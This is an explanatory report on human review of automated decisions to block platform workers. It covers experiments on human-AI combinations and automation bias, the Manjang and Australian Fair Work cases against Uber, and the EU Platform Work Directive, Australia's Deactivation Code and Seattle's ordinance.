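Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results (the standard deviation). If the standard deviation on a task is 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

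| Combination of people and AI compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 |

The third row matters most to a platform whose software is already more accurate than its reviewers. In those experiments, people made the results clearly worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. The average effect was also negative for choices between fixed options, such as whether to block an account (−0.27). It was positive for creating text or images (+0.19), but that could be due to chance.

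*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies with such a split may have differed in other ways.

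Results varied widely in both analyses, so a platform can't use the averages to predict how its own reviewers would perform. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the researchers chose tasks that were easy to study. In over 95% of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, however, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as an analyst does when she approves a block. Under the break-even rule, a review that lowers accuracy can still be worth its cost.

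### Changing an answer without knowing more

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people could improve an estimate if they had the same information as the software. The 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted American pupils' percentile ranks in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. Before each group of five pupils, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both kinds of estimate were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

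The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to accept the model's estimates unchanged and 184 to a group that could change them. Being able to make changes raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so rubber-stamping wasn't the main problem. But they adjusted the least accurate estimates, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than the others (60% compared with 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3). A likely reason is that an unusual pupil misleads a person and a model in the same way if both see the same nine facts.

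Some arithmetic shows why such changes do harm. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a reviewer's changes have a standard deviation of 7. The standard deviation of the remaining errors is:

**√(20² + 7² − 2 · r · 20 · 7)**

Here r is the correlation between her changes and the corrections that the estimates needed. If r is zero, the result is 21.2, so her changes make the estimates worse. They start to help once r exceeds 0.175, which is a weak correlation. A reviewer therefore needs only a little information that the software doesn't have. For Petra, the fictional driver with two phones, the repair receipt would be enough.

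Participants in the experiment also showed a mild form of automation bias. They changed the model's estimates as often as another person's, but by about 0.9 percentiles less, even though the two sets of estimates were nearly identical.

A fraud analyst who sees only the data behind the score is in much the same position as these participants, and she too may never learn which of her decisions were right. The results are less informative about trained reviewers who can look up other records or call the driver.

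### Bankers with the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten past personal loans and recommended whether a customer should invest in them. They first judged each loan on their own, then saw the AI's estimate of the risk and gave a final recommendation. The bankers could earn €10 for a correct answer.

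The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice. But with so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two.

The bankers also changed more decisions than the small difference in accuracy suggests. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, or about 81 out of 270. Since the only options were to invest or not, either the banker or the AI was right in each of these cases, but not both. A net loss of three percentage points is about eight cases, so the bankers must have corrected roughly 36 of the AI's mistakes and introduced about 45 of their own. If a team reviewing driver suspensions had the same record,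 its overall accuracy would be close to the algorithm's, but different drivers would lose their accounts.

In the next stage, the researchers gave advice to the bank's customers and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest in each of ten loans, and a lottery determined who received the actual returns. The researchers randomly told customers that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. For four loans, the AI's advice and the joint advice were identical. Customers followed this advice 79% of the time if they believed it came from a banker working with the AI, and 68% if they believed it came from the AI alone.

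Customers who received the joint advice followed it about as often whether or not the researchers mentioned the AI. Together with a later online experiment, this suggests that a human adviser made people more comfortable with the advice rather than more confident in its accuracy. Trusting the advice helped them in this case, because it was right for seven of the ten loans.

The effect could be harmful on a platform, because a driver who hears that a person has confirmed her suspension might be less likely to contest it, even if that person changed nothing. But she has more reason to contest the decision than a bank customer who is investing somebody else's money. The bankers probably did better than a busy review team would, because they spent about ten minutes on their ten loans, had no quota and earned money for being right.

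### Recruiters who can search for themselves

At the job portal Jobindex, recruiters can go beyond the software's list of candidates by searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 job searches over 27 months.

The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the share of qualified women that each process selected by the share of qualified men. If recruiters contacted 18% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, for example, the ratio would be 0.9. Recruiters who searched without the software produced fairer lists than the software did. Those who assessed its recommendations first and then searched produced the fairest lists.

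The recruiters did paid work on real vacancies, so the study resembles platform review more closely than a student experiment does. But they chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. The study also measured fairness between women and men, not whether recruiters found the best candidates, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

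### Why reviewers stop looking

Better software can make its reviewers less careful, because people who rarely find mistakes have little reason to keep looking for them. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who were "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced ones.

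If software is wrong on 1% of its flags and a reviewer handles 200 flags a day, an average of two will be wrong each day. If she approves every flag without looking, she will still be right 99% of the time, and her manager may think she is fast and accurate.

Quotas further discourage reviewers from overruling an algorithm if agreeing takes less time than disagreeing. A reviewer might confirm a flag in one minute but need ten to reverse it, because she has to write a justification and contact the driver. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no quota and could change an estimate by entering another number. Paid reviewers with a quota would probably intervene less often.

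Most experiments are also too short to measure fatigue. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice. At one minute per case, that would take half an hour, so we can't tell from these studies how participants would have performed at the end of a shift.

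A reviewer can show automation bias even when she studies both photos in a face match carefully. Suppose she normally accepts a selfie if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to show the account holder. After seeing the software's "no match" result, she might want to be 70% sure. She would then reject selfies she rates between 50% and 70%, even though the faces look no different to her.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang's face checks

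Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, started delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber told him it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Later that night, it told him he had failed a face check. Manjang replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and couldn't recognise him, and he asked for a person to review the photos. Uber confirmed its decision the next day.

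After Manjang sued Uber for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, Uber gave a different explanation, which is set out in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022). Uber said couriers could choose whether software or people compared their selfie with their profile photo. In a human check, the courier failed if at least two of three specialists decided that the photos didn't match. Three people also reviewed any selfie that the software rejected.

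According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 and passed them all. He chose human review for the other seven and failed one, in December 2020. In late April, Uber's systems triggered the block after detecting four login attempts at times and places suggesting that more than one person was using the account.

Uber restored Manjang's access in September 2021 because it could no longer find the December selfie to confirm the failure. It later recovered the photo, which was dark, and concluded that it probably showed him. If Uber's account is right, the software accepted his face every time and the human reviewers made the mistake.

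A majority vote among three reviewers prevents most wrongful rejections of clear selfies, but few of dark ones. If the reviewers err independently and each wrongly rejects 5% of clear selfies, the majority will reject only 0.7%. But if a photo is so dark that each reviewer has a 40% chance of rejecting it, the majority will reject it 35% of the time. Asking for a better photo would help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

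Uber also mishandled Manjang's request for a human review. Uber said the request should have gone to an independent review team, but it went to support staff, who couldn't see the face-check records. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), Uber admitted that it was "unable to establish what review (if any) took place". It also failed to tell Manjang that it had restored his access. Uber's managers noticed only after the press reported that he planned to sue.

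Manjang's lawyers disputed Uber's account. They argued that its records didn't include every selfie, and pointed out that Uber had originally blamed "continued mismatches" in his photos. They also argued that human face checks can disadvantage people from ethnic minorities, just as face recognition software can. The tribunal refused to dismiss the claim in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision after a hearing in September 2023. It scheduled a 17-day trial for November 2024.

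Uber settled before the trial, so no court decided which account was correct. The Equality and Human Rights Commission announced the settlement in March 2024 in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The commission and the App Drivers & Couriers Union had funded the case. Manjang continues to work for Uber Eats, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* reports that Uber denied that automated face checks had caused him to lose access and said its process included "robust human review".

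One mistake in seven checks is too little evidence to estimate how often Uber's specialists were wrong. But the case involves working reviewers instead of volunteers, and it shows that a request for review may never reach someone with the relevant records, a problem the experiments leave out.

### Do people find human intervention fairer?

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people judge a system that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city used either software alone or software together with a person.

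Participants considered the combination of person and software more capable and more benevolent. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought it had more integrity. Those who rated ability and integrity higher tended to consider the process fairer. Human intervention therefore seems to affect perceived fairness indirectly, and the effect may depend on whether people believe the person is competent and principled.

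That could help explain why earlier research had mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues describe two studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and human supervision. In one, a person supervised every decision, and in the other, only low-confidence decisions. Telling people that someone is supervising the software may not be enough to reassure them.

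The 223 participants read about a decision that didn't affect them. A courier who has just lost his income may care more about whether he can explain himself, and how soon. Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of how well a review works, because people can't see how many errors the reviewer misses. A platform could raise its fairness ratings by describing its reviewers' qualifications, even if those reviewers approved every block.

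### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

One remedy for automation bias is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has given her own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received an AI's assessment either before or after giving their own. Incorrect assessments affected their judgements, particularly when they came first.

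Suppose software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 flags, and a reviewer who judges each case before seeing its answer is wrong on 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only five flags, and they will disagree on 140, which a second reviewer can examine. If the reviewer instead sees the software's answer first and goes along with 80% of its mistakes, 40 wrong flags will pass unnoticed. The real benefit of judging first would be smaller than this, because some cases are difficult for both people and software.

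With this method, the reviewer has to work through every case from the beginning, so the software saves her little time. The method also gives her no new information. The German bankers judged each loan before seeing the AI's estimate, and they still seem to have introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Reviewers with a quota might enter a careless first answer because they know they can change it. A company could discourage this by checking the accuracy of first answers as well as final ones.

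### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A company can also limit human review to cases in which people are likely to do better than the software. Suppose the software is right on 98% of 900 high-confidence cases and 65% of 100 low-confidence ones, while a reviewer is right on 85% of each group. The company would then send only the low-confidence cases to the reviewer.

| Who decides | Correct out of 900 confident cases | Correct out of 100 uncertain cases | Total |
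|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 882 | 65 | 947 |
| Reviewer | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Software if confident, otherwise reviewer | 882 | 85 | 967 |

Dividing the cases gives the best result and requires a tenth of the reviewing. It may also help the reviewer stay alert, because the software would be wrong on about one in three of the cases she receives. But nobody reviews the 18 cases in which the software is confident and wrong. And if the reviewer were right on only 60% of the uncertain cases, the total number of correct decisions would fall to 942, fewer than the software gets right alone.

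Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, go further and send people only parts of a case. They tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model rated ten aspects of each paper, such as its originality and the strength of its evidence, and the researchers tried to predict the average score from human reviewers. They chose which aspects to refer to a person using a rule that, for a single aspect, amounts to:

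**value of asking = relevance² × variation in human answers that the AI can't predict**

Relevance is how strongly the unpredictable part of a person's answer affects the outcome. Suppose that in a fraud case, a question about photo quality has a relevance of 0.5 and an unpredictable variation of 0.8, while a question about a repair receipt has a relevance of 2 and an unpredictable variation of 0.3. Multiplying the square of the relevance by the variation gives a score of 0.2 for the photo question and 1.2 for the receipt question, so the company should ask a person about the receipt.

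Under this rule, a large gap between human and AI ratings isn't in itself a reason to ask a person. If software always rates photos ten points lower than people do, the company can add ten points. In the experiment, choosing aspects by how much people and AI disagreed worked substantially worse than the researchers' rule.

The predictions were almost as accurate with human ratings of three aspects as with all ten, and their average error was at most 0.013 higher. The best three aspects were the same for every paper, so a fixed list of questions would have been enough.

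The researchers used a language model to extract ratings of each aspect from existing reviews, so no reviewers took part in the experiment. The people who wrote those reviews had read the whole paper, whereas a paid reviewer who sees only three questions might miss something she would have noticed in the full file. The target was also the reviewers' own average score, so the study can't show whether the reviewers were right. A platform could test the method by having staff answer selected questions on some old cases and review others in full, then comparing both with the known outcomes.

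### Feedback and planted errors

Reviewers may also do better if they learn how their decisions turned out. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Berger and colleagues re-examined included experiments that gave participants the correct answer after each case. Participants who received both this feedback and explanations from the AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain. Those who received explanations but no feedback did clearly worse (g = −0.31).

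None of the studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Still, an explanation may plausibly be more useful to people who have learned when the AI tends to be wrong. If so, showing fraud analysts why the software flagged an account may not help much if they never learn what happened to the driver.

When outcomes arrive late, as in payment disputes, platforms could mix old cases with known outcomes into the new ones and tell reviewers the correct answer after they decide. Including cases the algorithm got wrong would at least let platforms measure how many errors reviewers catch, though none of these experiments tested whether it makes reviewers more careful.

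The reviewer in the earlier example meets two errors among 200 flags a day. If the company adds ten old flags a day that it knows to be wrong, she will meet 12 errors among 210 flags each day and 50 planted errors in a five-day week. If she catches 30 of those 50, her catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. After four weeks at the same rate, the margin falls to about seven points. At €3 per review, the planted flags cost €30 a day.

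The company also needs to plant flags it knows are correct, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by reversing every flag. Her decisions on old cases must not affect real accounts. The cases should look like ordinary work, with recent dates and the usual documents, or she may learn to recognise them and pay attention only to those. They should also count towards her quota, so that she doesn't have less time for the drivers who are waiting for a decision.

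## Laws that require a person to decide or review

A platform has little financial reason to train its reviewers well or test them with planted errors, because drivers bear most of the harm of a wrongful block. Three recent laws require platforms to involve a person. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person must make the decision to block a worker. Australia's Deactivation Code lets a platform suspend a worker before a person reviews the case, but a person must consider the worker's reply before the platform removes the worker permanently. In Seattle, a person with the authority to restore the account must answer the worker's challenge.

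The Seattle ordinance has applied since January 2025 and the Australian Code since February 2025. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so in time.

### What the EU directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is mainly meant to help platform workers claim employee status. It also regulates the software that manages these workers, including the self-employed. Under Article 10(5), "a human being" must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

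Article 10(5) sets no other requirements for the employee who approves a block. Elsewhere, the directive requires staff who oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects to have competence, training and the authority to override the software. The contact persons who explain decisions to workers must meet the same conditions, except that the directive doesn't expressly require them to have the power to override. A platform could argue that anyone on its staff can approve a block, although a court might apply the GDPR's test of meaningful intervention here too.

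The directive also protects oversight staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. If a reviewer reverses 30 blocks in a week while her colleagues reverse five, the platform can't punish her for disagreeing with the software. Discipline for missing a quota is harder to challenge, because if she misses a target of 200 cases a day by reading them carefully, the platform may claim that it disciplined her for being slow. Her best reply would be that the directive also requires enough staff for effective oversight.

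The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual automated decisions affect workers, and to involve the workers' representatives. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, they must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or stopping its use. The directive doesn't specify a method, so a platform could audit a random sample of blocked accounts or merely summarise the complaints it received.

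Under Article 11, a worker can demand an explanation of any decision that software has "taken or supported". This right applies even if a person was involved in the decision, so it would have helped the driver whom Uber interviewed in the Amsterdam case.

When a platform blocks an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the block takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

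These two deadlines can conflict, because a platform may have to correct a decision before its reply to the worker is due. Suppose a platform wrongly blocks a worker on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March. The platform must correct the mistake by 15 March but has until 24 March to reply.

Article 11 doesn't apply to "business users". The term comes from a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces and covers people who sell to consumers through a platform in a professional capacity, which could include self-employed drivers. These drivers would keep their right to a human decision under Article 10, but would have to rely on the 2019 regulation's weaker rules to get reasons for a decision or to complain about it.

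Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break these rules up to 4% of their worldwide turnover, the same limit that applied to Uber's fine in August 2026.

### Four countries out of 27

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver cited in Haász (2026). About ten other countries had finished their consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

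The delay matters because a directive generally creates no duties for private companies until it becomes national law. A driver in Berlin can't sue Uber for breaking Article 10(5) until Germany has passed a law implementing the directive. The EU's Court of Justice can put pressure on late governments by fining them, but a fine doesn't reopen a driver's account. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers.

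In the meantime, drivers in the other 23 countries depend mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which the European Commission wants to loosen. Under its November 2025 proposal, a company could leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. The present wording applies unless the European Parliament and the national governments approve the change.

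One of a driver's strongest arguments against an automatic block is currently that software doesn't need to make the decision alone, because an employee could have made it. Under the proposed change, that argument would no longer be enough, and the driver would have to argue that the block itself was unnecessary. The change would make less difference in Estonia or Italy, where the directive's rule on human decisions also applies and doesn't depend on Article 22.

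### Australia's Deactivation Code

In Australia, workers can challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which can order the platform to restore the account and pay for lost work. They have 21 days to apply, according to HLS Legal's *Riding the Waves of Change*.

Only some workers can bring an unfair deactivation claim. The law firm HR Legal (2025) lists the conditions, which include at least six months of regular work and earnings below a limit that was then A$183,100 a year. An average of 60 paid hours a month, or paid work on three days a week, counts as regular, but time spent waiting for orders doesn't count as paid. HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim* describes a courier whose claim failed because they had worked an average of only 1.77 days a week.

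The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* sets out the procedure for removing a worker from a platform. The platform normally has to warn the worker first. If the problem continues, the platform sends a preliminary notice with the reason and lets the worker reply and ask for a conversation. A "human representative" must then consider the reply, and the platform must make any further inquiries that are reasonably warranted. The platform may remove the worker only if it has a valid reason and considers, on reasonable grounds, that the facts are established.

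The Code lets platforms skip the warning if they have reasonable grounds to think that the matter calls for an immediate suspension, as in cases of fraud. Customers' complaints can be sufficient grounds. If a complaint is serious enough and the worker's reply doesn't adequately address it, the Code treats the complaint as established. A worker who doesn't know which trip the complaint concerns can easily fail to give an adequate reply.

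A platform also has a strong incentive to follow the procedure. If it does, the deactivation isn't unfair in law, and the platform needs only reasonable grounds for it. Otherwise, the Commission decides for itself whether the worker probably did what the platform alleges, and the platform has to prove it.

Neither the Code nor the protection against unfair deactivation applies to serious misconduct, which Australian regulations define to include fraud. A platform that accuses a worker of fraud may therefore try to avoid the procedure. The Fair Work Commission records that Uber used this argument against a driver named Al Hussein, whom it accused of sexually inappropriate behaviour. But an accusation alone isn't enough to avoid the procedure. In the Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), one issue was whether Amazon had established serious misconduct,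 and Amazon had to reactivate the worker and pay his lost earnings.

The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026* (2026) changed the Code in June 2026. The steps above come from the original version, which was in force when Uber removed the three workers discussed next.

### Five complaints and no reviewer in the witness box

Sajid Warraich had driven for Uber in Perth for more than four years and completed about 7,000 trips. Between December 2022 and May 2025, five riders complained about him. One alleged that he had made sexist comments, another that he had said he hated Chinese people, and a third that he had driven away after seeing the rider's ethnicity. Warraich denied all the allegations. Uber removed him in June 2025 for repeated discrimination.

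Warraich first saw the complaints during the legal proceedings. Uber had told him only what kind of behaviour riders had reported, and an employee said in a phone call that privacy rules prevented them from giving more detail. If he had known which trips the complaints concerned, he could have looked for the footage from the camera in his car, but by the time of the hearing he could no longer retrieve it.

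Uber said that human representatives had spoken to Warraich, considered his reply and made the decision, but none of them gave evidence. Uber instead called an industrial relations manager who had read the internal record of the case but had not worked on it. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), there was "minimal probative evidence that humans were involved in the process at all". Commissioner Lim found that Uber had given no proper warning and had not shown that a person had considered the reply as the Code requires, and ordered Uber to restore the account.

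The Amsterdam appeal court had faced much the same problem in 2023, when Uber described a review team but couldn't show what its members had contributed. In Perth, Uber had messages proving that people had phoned Warraich, but it couldn't prove that anyone had weighed his side of the story. Uber relied on the 2023 complaint even though it had reopened his account two days after receiving it, which is one sign that nobody had.

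The Commission accepted Warraich's account partly because he was the only witness who had been there, so the ruling doesn't establish that the riders lied.

### A reviewer who could consider five things

In Umair Ayyub's case, the Commission had better evidence of how the review worked. Ayyub had driven 18,000 trips for Uber in Canberra and then made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats. In late 2024 Uber introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85%, but didn't tell him about it until February 2025. It removed him in July.

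HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes how Uber Eats dismissed Ayyub, a driver. Software sent the warnings and the preliminary notice without any human involvement. A team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply but could consider only five prescribed matters, so it had to ignore his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings.

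Only 7.2% of the courier's deliveries received a rating. Of the last 100 ratings before the notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those came without a reason. If Uber had left out those nine, 80 of 91 ratings would have been positive, or 88%. A courier who pleases exactly 85% of customers will also, by chance, receive 20 or more negative ratings out of 100 about one time in ten.

Uber also required 85% positive ratings across a courier's last ten rated deliveries, which meant at least nine out of ten. A courier who pleases 90% of customers would fall short about a quarter of the time. A reviewer could have spotted these problems if Uber had allowed it.

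On 10 April 2026, a Full Bench of three Commission members ruled that the deactivation was unfair and ordered Uber to restore Ayyub's account. It held that the Code requires a judgment that weighs the relevant considerations, and that only a human can make that judgment. It also criticised Uber for taking five weeks to tell Ayyub of a decision it had made on 3 June. Uber had employed reviewers but given them too little authority to change the result.

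Two earlier applicants had challenged the same 85% threshold without a lawyer, and lost. Ayyub had help from the Transport Workers' Union and counsel, who raised issues that nobody had put to the Commission before. Whether a worker wins can therefore depend on help that few can afford by themselves.

Four riders complained that an Uber driver named Anwar was rude and aggressive. Uber considered his reply, then removed him in September 2025. He lost at the Commission, was refused permission to appeal, and then went to the Federal Court with arguments he had prepared using a large language model. The court attributed his misunderstanding of the law to the software. It dismissed the case in November 2026 and ordered him to pay costs, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026).

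### Seattle's ordinance

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance protects couriers and others who find work through the apps of larger companies, such as Uber Eats. It doesn't cover ride-hailing drivers, whose deactivations come under Washington State law.

Before blocking a worker, a company normally has to investigate fairly, show that the worker probably broke a reasonable rule, and give 14 days' notice. It can block a worker immediately for "egregious misconduct", which includes fraud, but must then finish the investigation within 14 days unless the circumstances are extraordinary.

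The ordinance gives workers more access to information than the other two laws do. The company must hand over the records on which it based the deactivation. If a complaint could put a customer in danger, the company may remove details that identify the customer, but it must provide the rest.

The worker has 90 days to challenge the decision, and the company must reply within 14 days. Someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the reply. In Warraich's case, Uber's manager could refer only to unnamed colleagues. A certificate identifies who is responsible, and a court could call that person as a witness, but it doesn't prove that they read the file carefully.

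Seattle's Office of Labor Standards enforces the ordinance, but until June 2027 it mainly checks whether companies follow the procedure, not whether a particular deactivation was justified. If a company follows the procedure but wrongly deactivates a courier, the courier therefore gets less help from the city than Warraich got from the Commission.

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued Seattle in December 2024, shortly before the ordinance took effect. They argued that it violated their freedom of speech by dictating what their deactivation policies and notices must contain. A federal judge declined to suspend the ordinance, and the companies appealed.

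### One fraud accusation under three laws

Suppose Petra, the fictional driver with two phones, was delivering meals when one of the phones broke, so that any of the three laws could apply. She has worked regularly for a year. At 7 pm on a Monday, the software flags her account for fraud.

In Estonia, software may flag a platform worker, but an employee has to decide whether to block them. Suppose the software flags Petra because of a problem caused by her broken phone. If the employee calls her first, she can explain the problem and keep working. If the employee blocks her without calling, she receives written reasons that day and can request a review, attaching the repair receipt.

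In Melbourne, the platform can suspend Petra immediately and send the preliminary notice as soon as is reasonably practicable. She replies with the receipt, and a human has to consider her reply. A person may also have to review the case before the suspension, because the platform can skip the warning only if it considers "on reasonable grounds" that the matter is urgent. If that phrase also requires the kind of human judgment that the Full Bench required in Ayyub's case, software can't apply the fraud exception alone.

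In Seattle, the platform can also block her immediately. The records it sends her would show two devices online under one account, so she would know what to explain. If she challenges the decision, someone who can reopen her account has to sign the answer.

| | EU directive | Australian Code | Seattle ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person must look | Before the block | Once she has replied, at the latest | Once she has challenged the block, at the latest |
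| What Petra learns | The reasons, in writing | The reason, in enough detail to understand it | The reason and the records behind it |
| Time limit for the answer | Two weeks | A reasonable time | 14 days |
| Who can restore the account | The platform, or a court if national law allows | The platform or the Fair Work Commission | The person who certifies the answer |

If Petra earns €80 an evening and works five evenings a week, a two-week wait for an answer costs her €800. The directive could prevent that loss, because a person decides on the block before she loses any work. But if that person approves it without thinking, she waits as long as she would in Seattle.

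An outside tribunal takes much longer. Warraich waited five months from his final notice to the Commission's order, and Ayyub waited nine. At Petra's rate, nine months without work would cost about €15,600, which few couriers could afford to lose. The Commission can order platforms to make up lost pay, minus what the worker earned elsewhere, but the money comes too late to pay bills due during the wait.

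Platforms sometimes restore an account before the Fair Work Commission rules. Uber removed a driver named Hotak in April 2025 after an alleged fight with passengers. Hotak said they had assaulted him when he asked them not to use drugs in his car. Uber reopened his account 41 days later, after he had gone to the Commission. It then argued that the Commission no longer had the power to grant him anything, according to Mondaq. The Full Bench instead set out principles for calculating lost pay, which the Commission later applied to Warraich. If Uber had been right, a platform could have avoided paying for a wrongful block by lifting it before the hearing.

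The Fair Work Commission (2026) has since ordered compensation for another driver whose account Uber had already restored. Uber had blocked the driver for 67 days over a background check.

### Cost and delay

Reviewing every block costs far less than reviewing every payment, because blocks are much rarer. Suppose that software proposes to block 1% of Uber's 9.4 million drivers and couriers each month, and that a review with a phone call costs €10. The reviews would cost €940,000 a month, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of Uber's roughly 1.4 billion monthly trips.

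Whether the money is well spent depends on how many blocks are wrong. In the earlier example, where 5% of fraud flags were mistaken, a review with a conversation was worth its cost if a wrongful block did more than €345 of harm. If half the flags were mistaken, that figure would fall to €30. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in which nearly a third of platform workers in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Workers with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, and the deactivations weren't all for fraud, but the true share of mistakes could easily be well above 5%.

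A better objection, at least to the EU directive, is that waiting for a person to decide causes delay. Australia and Seattle let a platform stop a suspected fraudster immediately and examine the case afterwards. Article 10(5) of the directive has no such exception. It would probably prohibit an automatic block that expires after two hours unless an employee confirms it, because software would still have decided to restrict the account. Even a short pause until the driver takes a new selfie might count as a restriction.

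A platform could respond by keeping reviewers on duty at all hours. If 20 urgent flags arrive at random times in an average hour and each takes six minutes to review, four reviewers can handle them with an average wait of about half a minute. Keeping four people on duty day and night takes about 17 full-time employees. A large platform can afford that, but a small one might struggle to.

Six minutes is enough to look at two photos or phone a courier, but not to investigate a complicated fraud. The platform would need a second, slower review before removing anyone permanently. If the first reviewers rush and approve almost everything, the directive will do little more than delay each automatic block by half a minute.

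### Safety

Uber's strongest complaint about the Australian law is that it puts dangerous drivers back on the road. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports on a driver whom three riders had accused, within four months, of speeding while using his phone. One said he had been texting and using YouTube. According to Uber's records, he had driven at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone.

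The driver denied it and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to reinstate him. The riders had not testified, and Crawford considered the raw driving data too limited to support Uber's interpretation of the speeds. He thought it conceivable that three riders had simply disliked the driver. Uber had also told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them properly. As of September 2026, Uber was appealing and objected that Crawford had judged the driver's credibility without hearing him in person.

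Three separate complaints in four months are stronger evidence than Crawford's remark suggests. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers who each make 500 trips in that time. Suppose also that one driver in 1,000 is dangerous and attracts a complaint of this kind on one trip in 100, while the rest are careful and attract a false one on one trip in 5,000. About 88 dangerous drivers and about 15 careful ones would then receive three or more complaints.

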